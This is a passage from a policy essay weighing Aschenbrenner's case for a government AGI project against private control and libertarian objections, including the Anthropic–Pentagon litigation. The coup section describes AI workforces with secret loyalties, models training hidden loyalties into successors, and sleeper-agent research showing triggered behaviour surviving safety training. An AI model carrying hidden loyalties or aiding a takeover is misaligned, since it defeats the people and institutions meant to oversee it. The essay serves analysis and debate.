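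One of Aschenbrenner's models for the wider circle of countries is Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced in December 1953. The United States supplied dozens of countries with research reactors, fuel and training in return for promises of peaceful use. Aschenbrenner would add a commitment not to use superintelligence offensively against members. In return, members would give up their own projects, make safety commitments and accept restrictions on uses with military value.

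Atoms for Peace also helped India get the bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor from Canada that used American heavy water. AI may be easier to share safely, because people can use a model over the internet without having its weights. The United States could cut off a country that broke the rules, but it could also cut off one that opposed it on trade. The Cairo Review warns that as Washington gains more power over the release of American models, open-source alternatives, especially Chinese ones, become more attractive. Nobody can take back weights that a country has already downloaded, so some governments might prefer a weaker Chinese model to a better American one that they could lose.

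## Who should command superintelligence: the state or a company

In most of the legal forms a government project could take, officials who answer to the president would make the final decisions about superintelligence instead of a company's CEO. Aschenbrenner thinks these officials should make them. The labs' weak security justifies only state protection, not state command, so he also has to show that a president would be a safer commander than a CEO.

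### The case against private command

Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that superintelligence will at first be the most powerful weapon in the world. Democracies decided long ago that elected governments should control their armed forces, and he asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal. A chief executive who controlled superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government, and would not need employees' help because AI would already be doing most of their work. Aschenbrenner also worries that labs have so few internal controls that an unvetted employee could "go rogue unnoticed".

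The labs' own safeguards have a poor record. Aschenbrenner concludes that special governance structures at AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". The test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. The board had legal control of the company and a duty to humanity rather than to investors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and most of the old board was gone.

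He also replies to people who would rather divide the power among several companies. The US military could already seize power, he writes, and Americans restrain it through elections, courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders, not by giving companies nuclear arsenals. In his view, the radical proposal is to trust private executives to become "benevolent dictators".

This is a convincing argument against leaving one executive in sole command. Voters cannot remove a company's chief executive, and OpenAI's board tried to remove its own and failed. But the case for a government project also depends on the checks on presidents continuing to work once presidents have superintelligence.

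### Hobbes and Burke

Part of Aschenbrenner's reasoning comes from Thomas Hobbes, whom he does not name. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that people with no common power above them live in a war of all against all, and escape it by submitting to a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace. Aschenbrenner writes in a footnote that "the government having the biggest guns was an enormous civilizational achievement", because courts replaced medieval fighting. If he is right, companies that each had their own superintelligence would resemble barons with private armies.

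History mostly supports Hobbes. Homicide rates in Western Europe fell by more than 90% between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century, and many historians partly credit stronger states. But Hobbes explains why a government should be stronger than its subjects, and says much less about how they can protect themselves from it. John Locke objected in 1689 that people who take care to avoid polecats and foxes would not feel safe being eaten by a lion, by which he meant an absolute ruler.

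Aschenbrenner draws on Edmund Burke to explain where that protection would come from. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Burke defended inherited institutions because they contain the experience of many generations, which no reformer can reproduce by designing new ones. Aschenbrenner calls his own case "simply a Burkean argument" because the American constitution and the habits around it have restrained the government for centuries, while the labs' charters are a few years old.

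Burke's defense of old institutions does not clearly support the Project, which would itself be a new institution, built in a hurry around a weapon that the framers of the Constitution never imagined. The old checks have also worked worst in the kind of emergency Aschenbrenner expects. During the Second World War, the United States remained a democracy, but its government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them citizens, and the Supreme Court upheld their exclusion from the West Coast in 1944.

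In the OpenAI episode, the board lost because it needed its staff, and the staff could leave. Their letter would have been a much weaker threat if AI had been doing most of their work. Armies have depended on people in the same way.

### When orders no longer need people

Aschenbrenner says the US military could seize power "if it wanted to", but the military has about 1.3 million active-duty members, who do not all want the same thing. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most soldiers in a coup want above all to avoid fighting each other, so the coup fails unless the plotters convince enough of them that it has already succeeded.

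On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force. 190 lawmakers got into the chamber and voted to end martial law, and it was over in about six hours. The soldiers' reluctance mattered as well as the law, and a robot would not be reluctant unless someone had designed it to refuse.

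Even dictators have always depended on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads some power through society. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine what would happen if AI could replace these people, which would remove this limit on leaders' power. They think the most likely plotters are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

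Davidson described three ways to seize power in an interview summarized by Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*:

- **A military coup.** A head of state or commander gets control of the army's drones and robots and uses them against the rest of the government.
- **Self-built force.** A private group uses AI to develop and produce its own weapons until it can defeat the army.
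- **Gradual takeover.** An elected leader uses AI to dismantle the checks on his power, for example by having loyal systems watch opponents and replace uncooperative officials.

All of these become easier if an AI workforce openly obeys one leader, if it appears to serve an institution while secretly obeying someone else, or if a few people have exclusive access to systems that are better than any human expert at strategy, hacking or weapons design. Secret loyalty is especially dangerous because AI will help build its successors. A chief executive could have one generation of models train the same loyalty into the next, and those models might later run military equipment for customers who knew nothing about the loyalty.

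No one has carried out such a coup, and the argument assumes AI much more capable than today's and an army willing to depend on it. The hidden loyalties are less speculative, because in 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a certain trigger appeared, and standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behavior. Training a model to behave normally for years and then help whoever planted the loyalty at the right moment would be much harder.

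These dangers apply to both the state and a company. Aschenbrenner's footnote about automated employees explains why a chief executive could act alone, but a president or project director would have the same automated workforce. If that workforce could carry out illegal orders without generals, the generals could no longer stop those orders by refusing them.

### One project or several companies

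A president who wanted to seize power would start with advantages over the chief executive of an AI lab. He already commands the army and the police agencies, and people are used to obeying his orders. A chief executive would have to build weapons or hack into the government's, and officials could cut the power to his data centers if they noticed in time. But voters choose presidents and can replace them, unlike the heads of the labs.

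Having several companies also means having several leaders who might attempt a coup. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each leader of an AI project has a 2% chance of attempting one, and that nobody could stop the leader of a single national project. With one project, the chance of a successful coup is 2%. With five companies, the chance of at least one attempt is almost 10%, but the other companies and the government could use their own AI to resist. If they stopped four attempts in five, the risk of a successful coup would be about the same as with one project. If they stopped nine in ten, it would be about half as high, and if they stopped only one in two, it would be more than twice as high.

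Competition therefore makes the country safer only if the competitors stay close. Anthropic and OpenAI were still close in late 2026, but an intelligence explosion could put one company far ahead within months, and that company might then be able to overpower everybody else. This is the best argument for putting AI research under government control before an intelligence explosion happens.

But a national project would create the same gap deliberately. Aschenbrenner wants it to be two years ahead of China. If the American labs merged into The Project, it would be at least as far ahead of every other American institution, including Congress, the courts and the states. If that lead would let The Project defeat the Chinese army, as he claims, it could presumably also defeat a state's National Guard.

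Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments avoid a single centralized project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and that they build protections against a coup into any project they do start. They also want the military to buy its AI from several suppliers, which would keep either a president or a chief executive from controlling both the army and the development of AI. This could still fail if all the suppliers used a component with the same hidden flaw.

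### "Regardless of the Administration"

Aschenbrenner writes that the country will need the government "regardless of the Administration". He published this five months before the 2024 election, when he couldn't know who would be president during the intelligence explosion. The phrase follows from his Burkean argument, which relies on institutions rather than the character of whoever runs them.

It also commits him to the view that the checks must be strong enough to restrain the worst president Americans might plausibly elect. A country with ordinary weapons can survive a bad president and vote for another one, but a president who commands superintelligence might need only one term to make himself impossible to remove.

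Aschenbrenner's schedule makes the problem worse, because he expects the intelligence explosion to be underway in 2028 and 2029. Americans vote for a new president on November 7, 2028, and the winner takes office 74 days later. No earlier American president has had to hand over a weapon that was improving as quickly as AI would be then. If AI research were going ten times as fast as before, the outgoing administration would oversee about two years' worth of progress in those 74 days, possibly after its party had lost.

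*The AI guys meet national security*, a critical reply from June 2024, criticizes Aschenbrenner for expecting that ordinary politics will give way once people understand how powerful AI will be, so that permits, environmental rules and antitrust law no longer obstruct the trillion-dollar cluster. His case for state command assumes that the constitutional limits on presidents would survive the same emergency. Those limits are older and more respected than environmental rules, but a president who said that China was weeks from victory would have a strong excuse for setting them aside too.

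### Sole authority over nuclear weapons

Aschenbrenner treats command of nuclear weapons as an example of how a democracy should handle a terrible weapon. But American presidents can order a nuclear launch without the agreement of Congress, the cabinet or any general. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares this power with that of AI executives. She writes that Altman and Amodei cannot kill millions of people in half an hour, but each can release a model that other people might later use to do enormous harm.

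Gibbons thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons is useful because it shows the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Some members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with leaving the decision to the president alone. Some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree. Her argument therefore counts against giving sole control to a president as well as to a company executive, and The Project would give a president that control if it copied the nuclear chain of command.

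Even this system has depended on people at times. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about Richard Nixon's state of mind, told commanders to check with him or the secretary of state before carrying out an unusual nuclear order from the president. He later said he had no legal authority to do this. An automated chain of command would need such a check built into it, and a president might object.

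The usual defense of sole authority is that a president might have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles. Decisions about training and releasing a model take days or weeks, so there is time for several people to agree. Speed would matter more if AI systems were already fighting each other, but that would justify separate rules for emergency defense, not one person's control of the whole project.

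### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, disputed who should set limits on the military use of AI. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

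Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, Trump barred Anthropic from federal agencies. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk the same day and said no military contractor could do any business with it.

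Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His under secretary, Emil Michael, said Anthropic had told the Pentagon at a December meeting to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Michael also feared that Anthropic might change how Claude behaved during a war. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, although Amodei later told the Pentagon the company had no objection to it.

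Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to cover. Amodei said that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers.

Hegseth used two different laws against the company, so on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts. They disagreed.

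| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defense procurement law about sabotage by an "adversary" | A broader procurement security law of 2018 |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
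| The risk from Anthropic | No real evidence that it would sabotage Claude | It could change future versions, whatever its motives |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude or switch off a model after delivering it. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage. On the morning of March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, but she ruled against the government because it had gone much further.

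In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit sided with the Pentagon under the other law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department can't keep using an old one forever. It held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deception and subversion, not a supplier that was open about its restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would have to give in or risk the same label.

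Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, including one from former service secretaries and retired senior officers. The only brief supporting the government came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement on the California case, Thayer (2026) argued that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

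On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by mid-November. Morse thinks it will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

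The dispute gives Aschenbrenner some support. The Pentagon had a legitimate grievance, because generals don't want to plan operations around a supplier's terms of service, and in a democracy elected officials should decide how to fight a war. His prediction that Washington would not tolerate a private veto over military AI was also right, at least for this administration.

The Anthropic case gives more support to people who fear state command. One court found that the president and the defense secretary had tried to cripple the company for criticizing them, which is the kind of conduct the checks in "Situational Awareness" are meant to prevent. The courts did respond, but Lin's final ruling came six months after Hegseth's order. At ten times the normal pace of research, six months would bring five years of progress. Judges also defer to the military more in wartime. When the appeals court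 refused in April to suspend the designation, it cited the "active military conflict" then underway, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The Pentagon's demand for all *lawful* uses exposes a gap in Aschenbrenner's list of checks. Officers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, but that duty doesn't cover surveillance that no law yet forbids. In this dispute a private supplier objected, but under The Project there would be no private supplier to do so.

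Having several suppliers also limited the damage to both the Pentagon and Anthropic. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that the Pentagon was quickly moving its classified work to other companies' models. Neither side therefore had to give in over Anthropic's limits, as one would have had to if the labs had merged.

### Checks on The Project

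Aschenbrenner admits that almost nobody has worked out what checks or chain of command a government project would need to be sane. The most concrete of his few suggestions is Senate confirmation of senior officials. Confirmation might keep out an obvious crony, but it would not limit the orders given after an official takes office. A president can also usually dismiss the officials he appoints, and federal law generally lets an acting official fill a vacancy for up to 210 days. If progress sped up tenfold, that period would see almost six years of progress at the earlier pace.

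Congress could also refuse to fund The Project. This check is strong while The Project is building data centers but weak afterward, because running a finished model takes much less money than developing it. Gladstone AI's proposal for funding that does not expire each year would weaken this check from the start.

The best replacement for officers who refuse illegal orders may be AI that refuses them. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to obey the law and reject requests to help with a coup, and independent teams to search the models for hidden loyalties. They also propose that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to seize power. A model trained this way could be harder to corrupt than a general, because bribes and threats against family would not work on it. But whoever controls its training can change what it refuses, so that person should not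 be the president or anyone the president can dismiss.

The ruling in Washington allows the Pentagon to exclude a company because it could train a model to withhold some function, even if the company meant well. The judges were considering lawful uses, and helping with a coup is not one. But in the hard cases, a president will say the orders are lawful. A developer that trained a model to question such orders would risk losing its government contracts, unless Congress had required the training.

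Consent from allies would be the weakest safeguard against a coup. It is modeled on the Quebec Agreement, which gave Britain a say over the use of the bomb against other countries but not over what the American government did at home. Allies could gain real influence by holding something The Project needed, such as one of several keys required to run its most powerful model. American officials would probably resist giving a foreign government that power, but they could give some of the keys to Congress and the courts. Congress would have to require this before the model existed, because a president who already commanded superintelligence alone would have little reason to sign the law.

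## Libertarian and classical-liberal objections

Libertarians would object to The Project even if Congress and the courts could restrain it, because they think governments are bad at running technology and dangerous when they control it. Aschenbrenner used to be close to this view. He writes in Situational Awareness that he is "a big believer in the American private sector" and that he thought about AGI that way too until he joined an AI lab. The libertarian economist Tyler Cowen was an early mentor who talked him out of graduate school. Cowen also helped start Progress Studies, a movement that studies how societies innovate, and in a footnote Aschenbrenner asks his friends in the movement to work out how to make The Project effective.

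Aschenbrenner makes an exception for superintelligence partly because he thinks there will be no free market in it to preserve. Patel, who calls himself a "libertarian-type person", asked him what the point of beating China was if the United States had to put its most important technology under top-down control to do it. Aschenbrenner replied that the computers would cost so much that only two or three companies could compete, and one of them might be six months ahead. He thinks the choice is whether the government or a chief executive controls superintelligence.

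### The ownership plans of June 2026

Libertarians wrote most about nationalizing AI in June 2026, but they were responding to plans other than Aschenbrenner's. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, which would give the public votes and board seats. Trump had discussed a "partnership" in which Americans would receive pieces of the companies. Arguments against public ownership of shares do not necessarily apply to a guarded defense project, so some of these critics answer Aschenbrenner only indirectly.

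David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, blamed the companies for the popularity of these ideas. In a June 5 post, he complained that their chief executives had talked up AI's enormous risks without explaining its benefits (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had begun to take back their predictions of massive job losses, but Sacks thought public trust had already been damaged. He wrote that he "could almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax". Alex Karp, chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, made a similar point about the companies' talk of layoffs, according to Fortune.

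Sacks is probably right about the politics. When a company warns that its product could put millions out of work or threaten humanity, people naturally ask why a company should own it. But his remark doesn't address whether the warnings are true. If they are, keeping quiet would only have postponed the question of ownership.

### What competing labs discover

Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument against central planning in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". Planners need to know what millions of people know about their own work and surroundings, such as which ship is about to sail half empty, and nobody can collect all that knowledge in one office. Prices let people act on this knowledge without sharing it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, although few of them know what caused the shortage.

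Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* that if officials chose which AI firms and methods to support, people would try fewer ideas and existing companies would face less competition. He calls markets "a discovery process" and points out that some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago.

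In AI research, much of this knowledge consists of judgments about which methods will work. jhallard notes that the effects of these judgments compound. OpenAI, for example, invested early in models that reason before answering, and still benefits from that decision on math and science tests. A lab's choice of model design also affects what infrastructure it buys, what its staff learn and what it can try a year later. Only a handful of researchers have certain necessary skills, and a merged project might assign them all to the same idea.

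Suppose four labs each try a different solution to a problem, and each solution has a 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76%. A merged project that chose one of the four would have a 30% chance, though it could give that solution four times as many chips. If it tried all four, it would have to divide its chips among them much as the separate labs had, and would lose much of the advantage of merging.

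Patel raised the same worry in practical terms. At least three companies have teams that train large models from scratch, each with its own methods, and someone in a merged project would have to decide which risks to take on an expensive training run. Aschenbrenner answered that Google's merger of its two AI labs, Brain and DeepMind, had been messy but successful. He suggested that a merged project could do the first stage of training with one lab's code and chips and the second stage with another's. Patel pointed out that Brain and DeepMind already belonged to the same company and had merged much earlier in the development of AI.

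Aschenbrenner's favorite precedent, Operation Warp Speed, supports Hayek's argument. The government paid several companies to develop vaccines based on three different technologies, and did not merge the companies. The Manhattan Project is a better precedent for Aschenbrenner because it pursued several methods at once under one command. When its scientists found in 1944 that their first design for a plutonium bomb would not work, they switched to another that a small group had been studying since 1943. So a single project can keep developing alternatives if its leaders know how uncertain they are and have money to spare.

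Hayek's knowledge argument also has less force inside a company than between companies, because a lab's managers already assign chips and people by command. It is therefore strong against merging the labs into one but weak against the government paying several labs to work separately. It may weaken further if automated researchers can test many ideas, although they would still have to share the chips.

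### Budgets, favorites and outsiders

Public-choice theory, which James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock helped found in the 1960s, assumes that officials pursue their own interests much as people in business do. William Niskanen argued in 1971 that agency heads try to enlarge their budgets because their pay, reputation and power usually grow with the budget. The same year, George Stigler argued that established companies often want regulation because it keeps new competitors out.

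Thierer cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided where American airlines could fly and what they could charge. It let in no new major airline between 1938 and the late 1970s, when President Carter put the economist Alfred Kahn in charge. Kahn had written that a commission responsible for an industry comes to identify the public interest with the companies it relies on. He concluded that the board could not be reformed and helped abolish it.

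A government project would have a similar reason to protect the labs in it. In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) warn about a government that regulates companies, buys from them and owns shares in them. A regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that would reduce the value of those shares, and a purchasing office might favor companies whose shares the government owned. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* raises a similar concern about Washington being military partner, regulator, customer and shareholder at once.

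There is some evidence that government shareholders behave this way. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) recall in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* that when the Treasury controlled General Motors after the 2008 financial crisis, politicians lobbied over which dealerships and factories would close. Thierer reports that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. AI companies also have reasons to want a partnership with the state. Ma, citing the news site NOTUS, reports that Altman first suggested to Trump in early 2025 that the government take shares in AI companies.

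The defense industry's record is evidence against Aschenbrenner's plan, although he uses Boeing and Lockheed Martin as models. The Pentagon found in 2022 that the number of major aerospace and defense contractors had fallen from 51 to 5 since the 1990s. A joint venture between Boeing and Lockheed Martin once launched nearly all large military satellites. SpaceX had to sue the Air Force in 2014 to compete with it, and by 2025 was winning more of the launches. Under The Project, a startup with a better method for training models might not even be allowed to know what the government wanted to buy.

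Aschenbrenner says he is "under no illusions about the government", but argues that the labs have bad incentives too. Competition could push them all to rush through an intelligence explosion, and he doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up. This is a fair reply, because the government should be compared with the companies that actually exist, which are flawed too. But a project director whose budget depends on fast progress would also have a reason to ignore warnings, and there would be no rival lab to expose the mistake. When Patel asked whether officials would be competent, Aschenbrenner said that America has a "very deep bench" of good managers. That addresses their ability, but competent managers would still respond to the incentive to ignore warnings.

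### Researchers, users and emergency powers

Aschenbrenner says openly that The Project's staff would face extreme vetting and constant monitoring, work in rooms built for secret information, and have "reduced freedom to leave". He does not explain whether he means leaving the site or the job. The United States restricted both during the Second World War. Guards controlled who came and went at Los Alamos, and from 1943 workers in essential industries generally needed official clearance to change jobs.

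A researcher could accept these conditions voluntarily, as soldiers and intelligence officers do. Many companies also limit what their employees may do after they leave. But an engineer who dislikes one lab's rules can now move to another, and under The Project there might be nowhere else to do frontier research. The government could also end a career by revoking a clearance. In 1954 it revoked the clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, partly because of his past communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. He never again did secret work for the government.

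A government AGI project could also threaten the people who use AI. Sacks thought a "central government AI" would be worse than a government digital currency, because officials could use it to rewrite history, watch Americans and reward approved behavior. He feared that its operators would use it against conservatives. Greg Lukianoff, who heads a free-speech organization, warned in a passage quoted by Thierer that a monopoly on advanced AI would let a government "distort the production of knowledge itself". These fears apply mainly if the government controls the chatbots people use every day. A project confined to weapons and research would threaten free speech less, but The Project would take over the companies that make those chatbots.

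Dean Ball, who drafted much of Trump's AI Action Plan, explained the surveillance problem in an EconTalk podcast episode published by the Hoover Institution (2026). Weather apps often sell their users' location records, which the government can legally buy in many cases. In the past it lacked the staff to study more than a few people closely. AI could give it the equivalent of tens of millions of analysts without any change in the law.

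Ball has also objected to secrecy. *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI Could Lead to 'Very Scary Outcomes'* (Richmond, 2026) reports his warning that civil liberties would suffer if officials moved AI oversight into the intelligence agencies and classified it. Ball had just joined OpenAI, which has an interest in who oversees it. Less than four months later, Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, though the task force has made some of its work public.

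The economic historian Robert Higgs explains why such arrangements tend to last. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argues that the American government grows sharply in wars and depressions and shrinks afterward, but not to its earlier size, because people get used to the new powers and officials and businesses come to depend on them. For example, employers began withholding income tax from wages in 1943 to help pay for the war, and still do. Milton Friedman, later one of the best-known critics of big government, helped design the system as a young Treasury economist. Similarly, President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since.

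Emergency powers do not always last. The government had ended most of its wartime rationing and price controls by 1947, and Operation Warp Speed left the vaccine companies in private hands. Powers seem to last longest when they burden voters little or are hard to see, which is truer of secrecy rules than of rationing. Patel made an argument similar to Higgs's, calling nationalization "a one-way function", and asked why the government should not wait for better evidence about how fast AI would progress.

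Aschenbrenner replied that nobody would nationalize anything until it was clear what was happening, and that the government would probably act too late. He expects the First Amendment to stay important and wants developers to make AI systems follow the Constitution. He also argues that American institutions have survived every test so far. Patel answered that they had nearly broken several times. None of this directly addresses Higgs's expectation that powers will outlast an emergency even in a country that remains a democracy. A law that ended The Project's special powers on a fixed date would be a better answer, but Aschenbrenner does not propose one, and Congress could renew the powers.

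### Open models and defensive technology

Some libertarians want to spread AI's power instead of guarding it. In his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as secure software, rapid vaccine development and cleaner indoor air. If ordinary people are hard to attack, they have less need for a powerful protector who might turn on them.

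Bednar, in *Situational awareness on A(S/G)I*, replies to Aschenbrenner from a "cypherpunk" perspective, that of people who use encryption to protect themselves from governments. He agrees that superintelligence is coming and that nobody will stop it. But he does not trust an army with it, and compares it to Tolkien's Ring of Power. The Manhattan Project, he points out, ended with the government using its bomb on thousands of civilians. He also doubts that the military is competent, since it cannot get its accounts right. (The Pentagon failed eight annual audits in a row between 2018 and 2025, although bad bookkeeping is weak evidence that it would guard secrets badly.)

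Bednar prefers that labs publish everything. If they won't, he wants them to buy the best private security available, which he thinks would be better than the government's. Publishing spreads the power widely, while private security leaves it with a few companies. Protection against a foreign state also requires some things companies can't buy, such as intelligence about its spies.

Aschenbrenner has three objections to publishing the best models:

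- China would get American superintelligence for free and could then build more computers to run it.
- Terrorists and small dictatorships would get the means to make terrible weapons.
- Frontier computers will cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so a community of volunteers will not be able to build AGI.

Aschenbrenner still thinks open-weight models will be valuable if they are about two years behind the best ones. He told Patel that it would be an open question whether defenders could cope with models that old, and that the most dangerous capabilities might need restrictions.

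He was right about the cost, since only a few companies build frontier models. But he expected open-weight models to fall much further behind than they did. In December 2026, the best one trailed the frontier by about three months. The best ones also came from China, so Americans were getting advanced Chinese models for free rather than the reverse. An American project could keep its own weights secret but could not stop Chinese companies from publishing theirs, so defenders would have months instead of years to prepare.

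Open models would be a weaker check on power during an intelligence explosion. If progress sped up tenfold, a three-month lag would be equivalent to a lag of two and a half years at the normal pace. The Project would also have far more chips to run its models than any group of citizens. An open model could help citizens find flaws in their own software or examine official claims, but it would not make them as powerful as the government.

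How well defense works depends on the threat. Aschenbrenner gave Patel the example of an attacker who releases 1,000 different synthetic viruses, far too many to develop vaccines for in time. Buterin has a partial answer, because air filters work against airborne viruses that nobody has identified yet. But making and installing the filters takes years, while an attacker might need only weeks. Aschenbrenner also hopes that a universal defense will eventually make the world stable again, so he and Buterin disagree mainly about how to get through the period before then.

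In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin went beyond dispersion and suggested that governments might need a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two if superintelligence became an imminent danger. The chips would need regular permission from several international bodies to keep running. That would be one of the largest restrictions on private property in history, which suggests that even people who distrust central power find superintelligence a difficult problem.

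### Whether superintelligence belongs to national defense

Most libertarians accept that the state should defend the country, though anarchist libertarians such as Murray Rothbard disagree. Adam Smith called defense the first duty of government, and Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), allowed even his minimal state to protect people from violence. The economic reason is that an army protects everyone in a country whether or not they pay for it, so a private army would have trouble collecting enough money. If superintelligence is a weapon, most libertarians seem to have already agreed that the government should be responsible for it.

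*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* questions whether a government AGI project is inevitable. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, but private companies mostly invented it and still produce most of it. The same is true of steel, explosives and computers. The government buys what it needs, often without being the largest customer. On this view, AI is another technology that armies use, and nationalizing it would cost a lot and add little to security.

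Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence will be more like nuclear weapons than like the internet. When Patel said that a modern fertilizer factory could have blown up ancient Rome, Aschenbrenner replied that the factory's owner still could not overthrow the US government, whereas a company with superintelligence might. That is a good reason to treat superintelligence differently from electricity, but only if his claims about its military power are true. If it improves armies' designs and planning but they still need years to turn these into weapons, it is more like computing than like nuclear weapons.

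Ball called the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons "quite poor". He expects people to use AI to learn and express themselves, as they used the printing press, so government control of AI would affect freedoms that control of plutonium does not. But he conceded that a supplier of weapons should not decide which wars the government may fight. Russ Roberts, the host, said that the conversation would be very different if AI were useful only to the military.

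The critics also disagree about how much the government should do. Cowen's column "How to Lose the AI Arms Race" in The Free Press (March 2026) opposed nationalization on practical grounds. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he pointed out that private companies built the strongest models even in China, that top researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, and that governments have a poor record with advanced software. He also had a moral worry. In an excerpt on his blog, Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he wrote that the biggest risk is that a government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself", and gave the Vietnam War as an example of how America can go wrong.

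Ball accepts more regulation than the others. TBPN Digest (2026) reports that he would have officials oversee whole labs, somewhat as they oversee banks, and use the Defense Production Act to direct computing power in an emergency. He told Wiblin that superintelligence of some kind will very likely arrive within 20 years, and he worries about the power of AI companies worth $50 trillion. But for now he would rather risk too much private power than too much public power, because companies lack the government's monopoly on legitimate violence and he has little trust in an unchecked president. At the other extreme, the economist Nighohossian argues in *The government has no business in AI* that AI is "not a special case that justifies state production".

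| Critic | What the government may do | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Thierer | Apply general taxes and regulations | Political control of innovation and speech |
| Huddleston and DeHaven | Enforce existing laws and limit its own use of AI | A government that regulates, buys and owns |
| Tyler Cowen | Buy private technology for the military, carefully | An American government that acts without restraint |
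| Dean Ball | Oversee labs like banks and direct chips in an emergency | An unchecked president |
| Bednar | Preferably nothing | A military that uses what it builds |

Aschenbrenner asked Patel who would use such weapons, and whether Amodei would launch an attack on Chinese data centers like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program. A libertarian can answer that the government should buy the tools and launch the attack itself. Patel added that Microsoft's chief executive could already order his engineers to break into the president's computer. Aschenbrenner replied that the government "wouldn't let them do that".

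This answer works only because the government is stronger than Microsoft. To stay stronger than an AI lab, the government might need models as good as the lab's, enough chips to run them, and the power to ban private armies, but it would not necessarily need to be the only one with superintelligence. The defense exception therefore justifies giving the government superintelligence and barring companies from waging war. It justifies a single national project only if one lab could overpower the government before officials could react, or if no arrangement with private labs could keep the technology from foreign enemies.

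### The promised return to private markets

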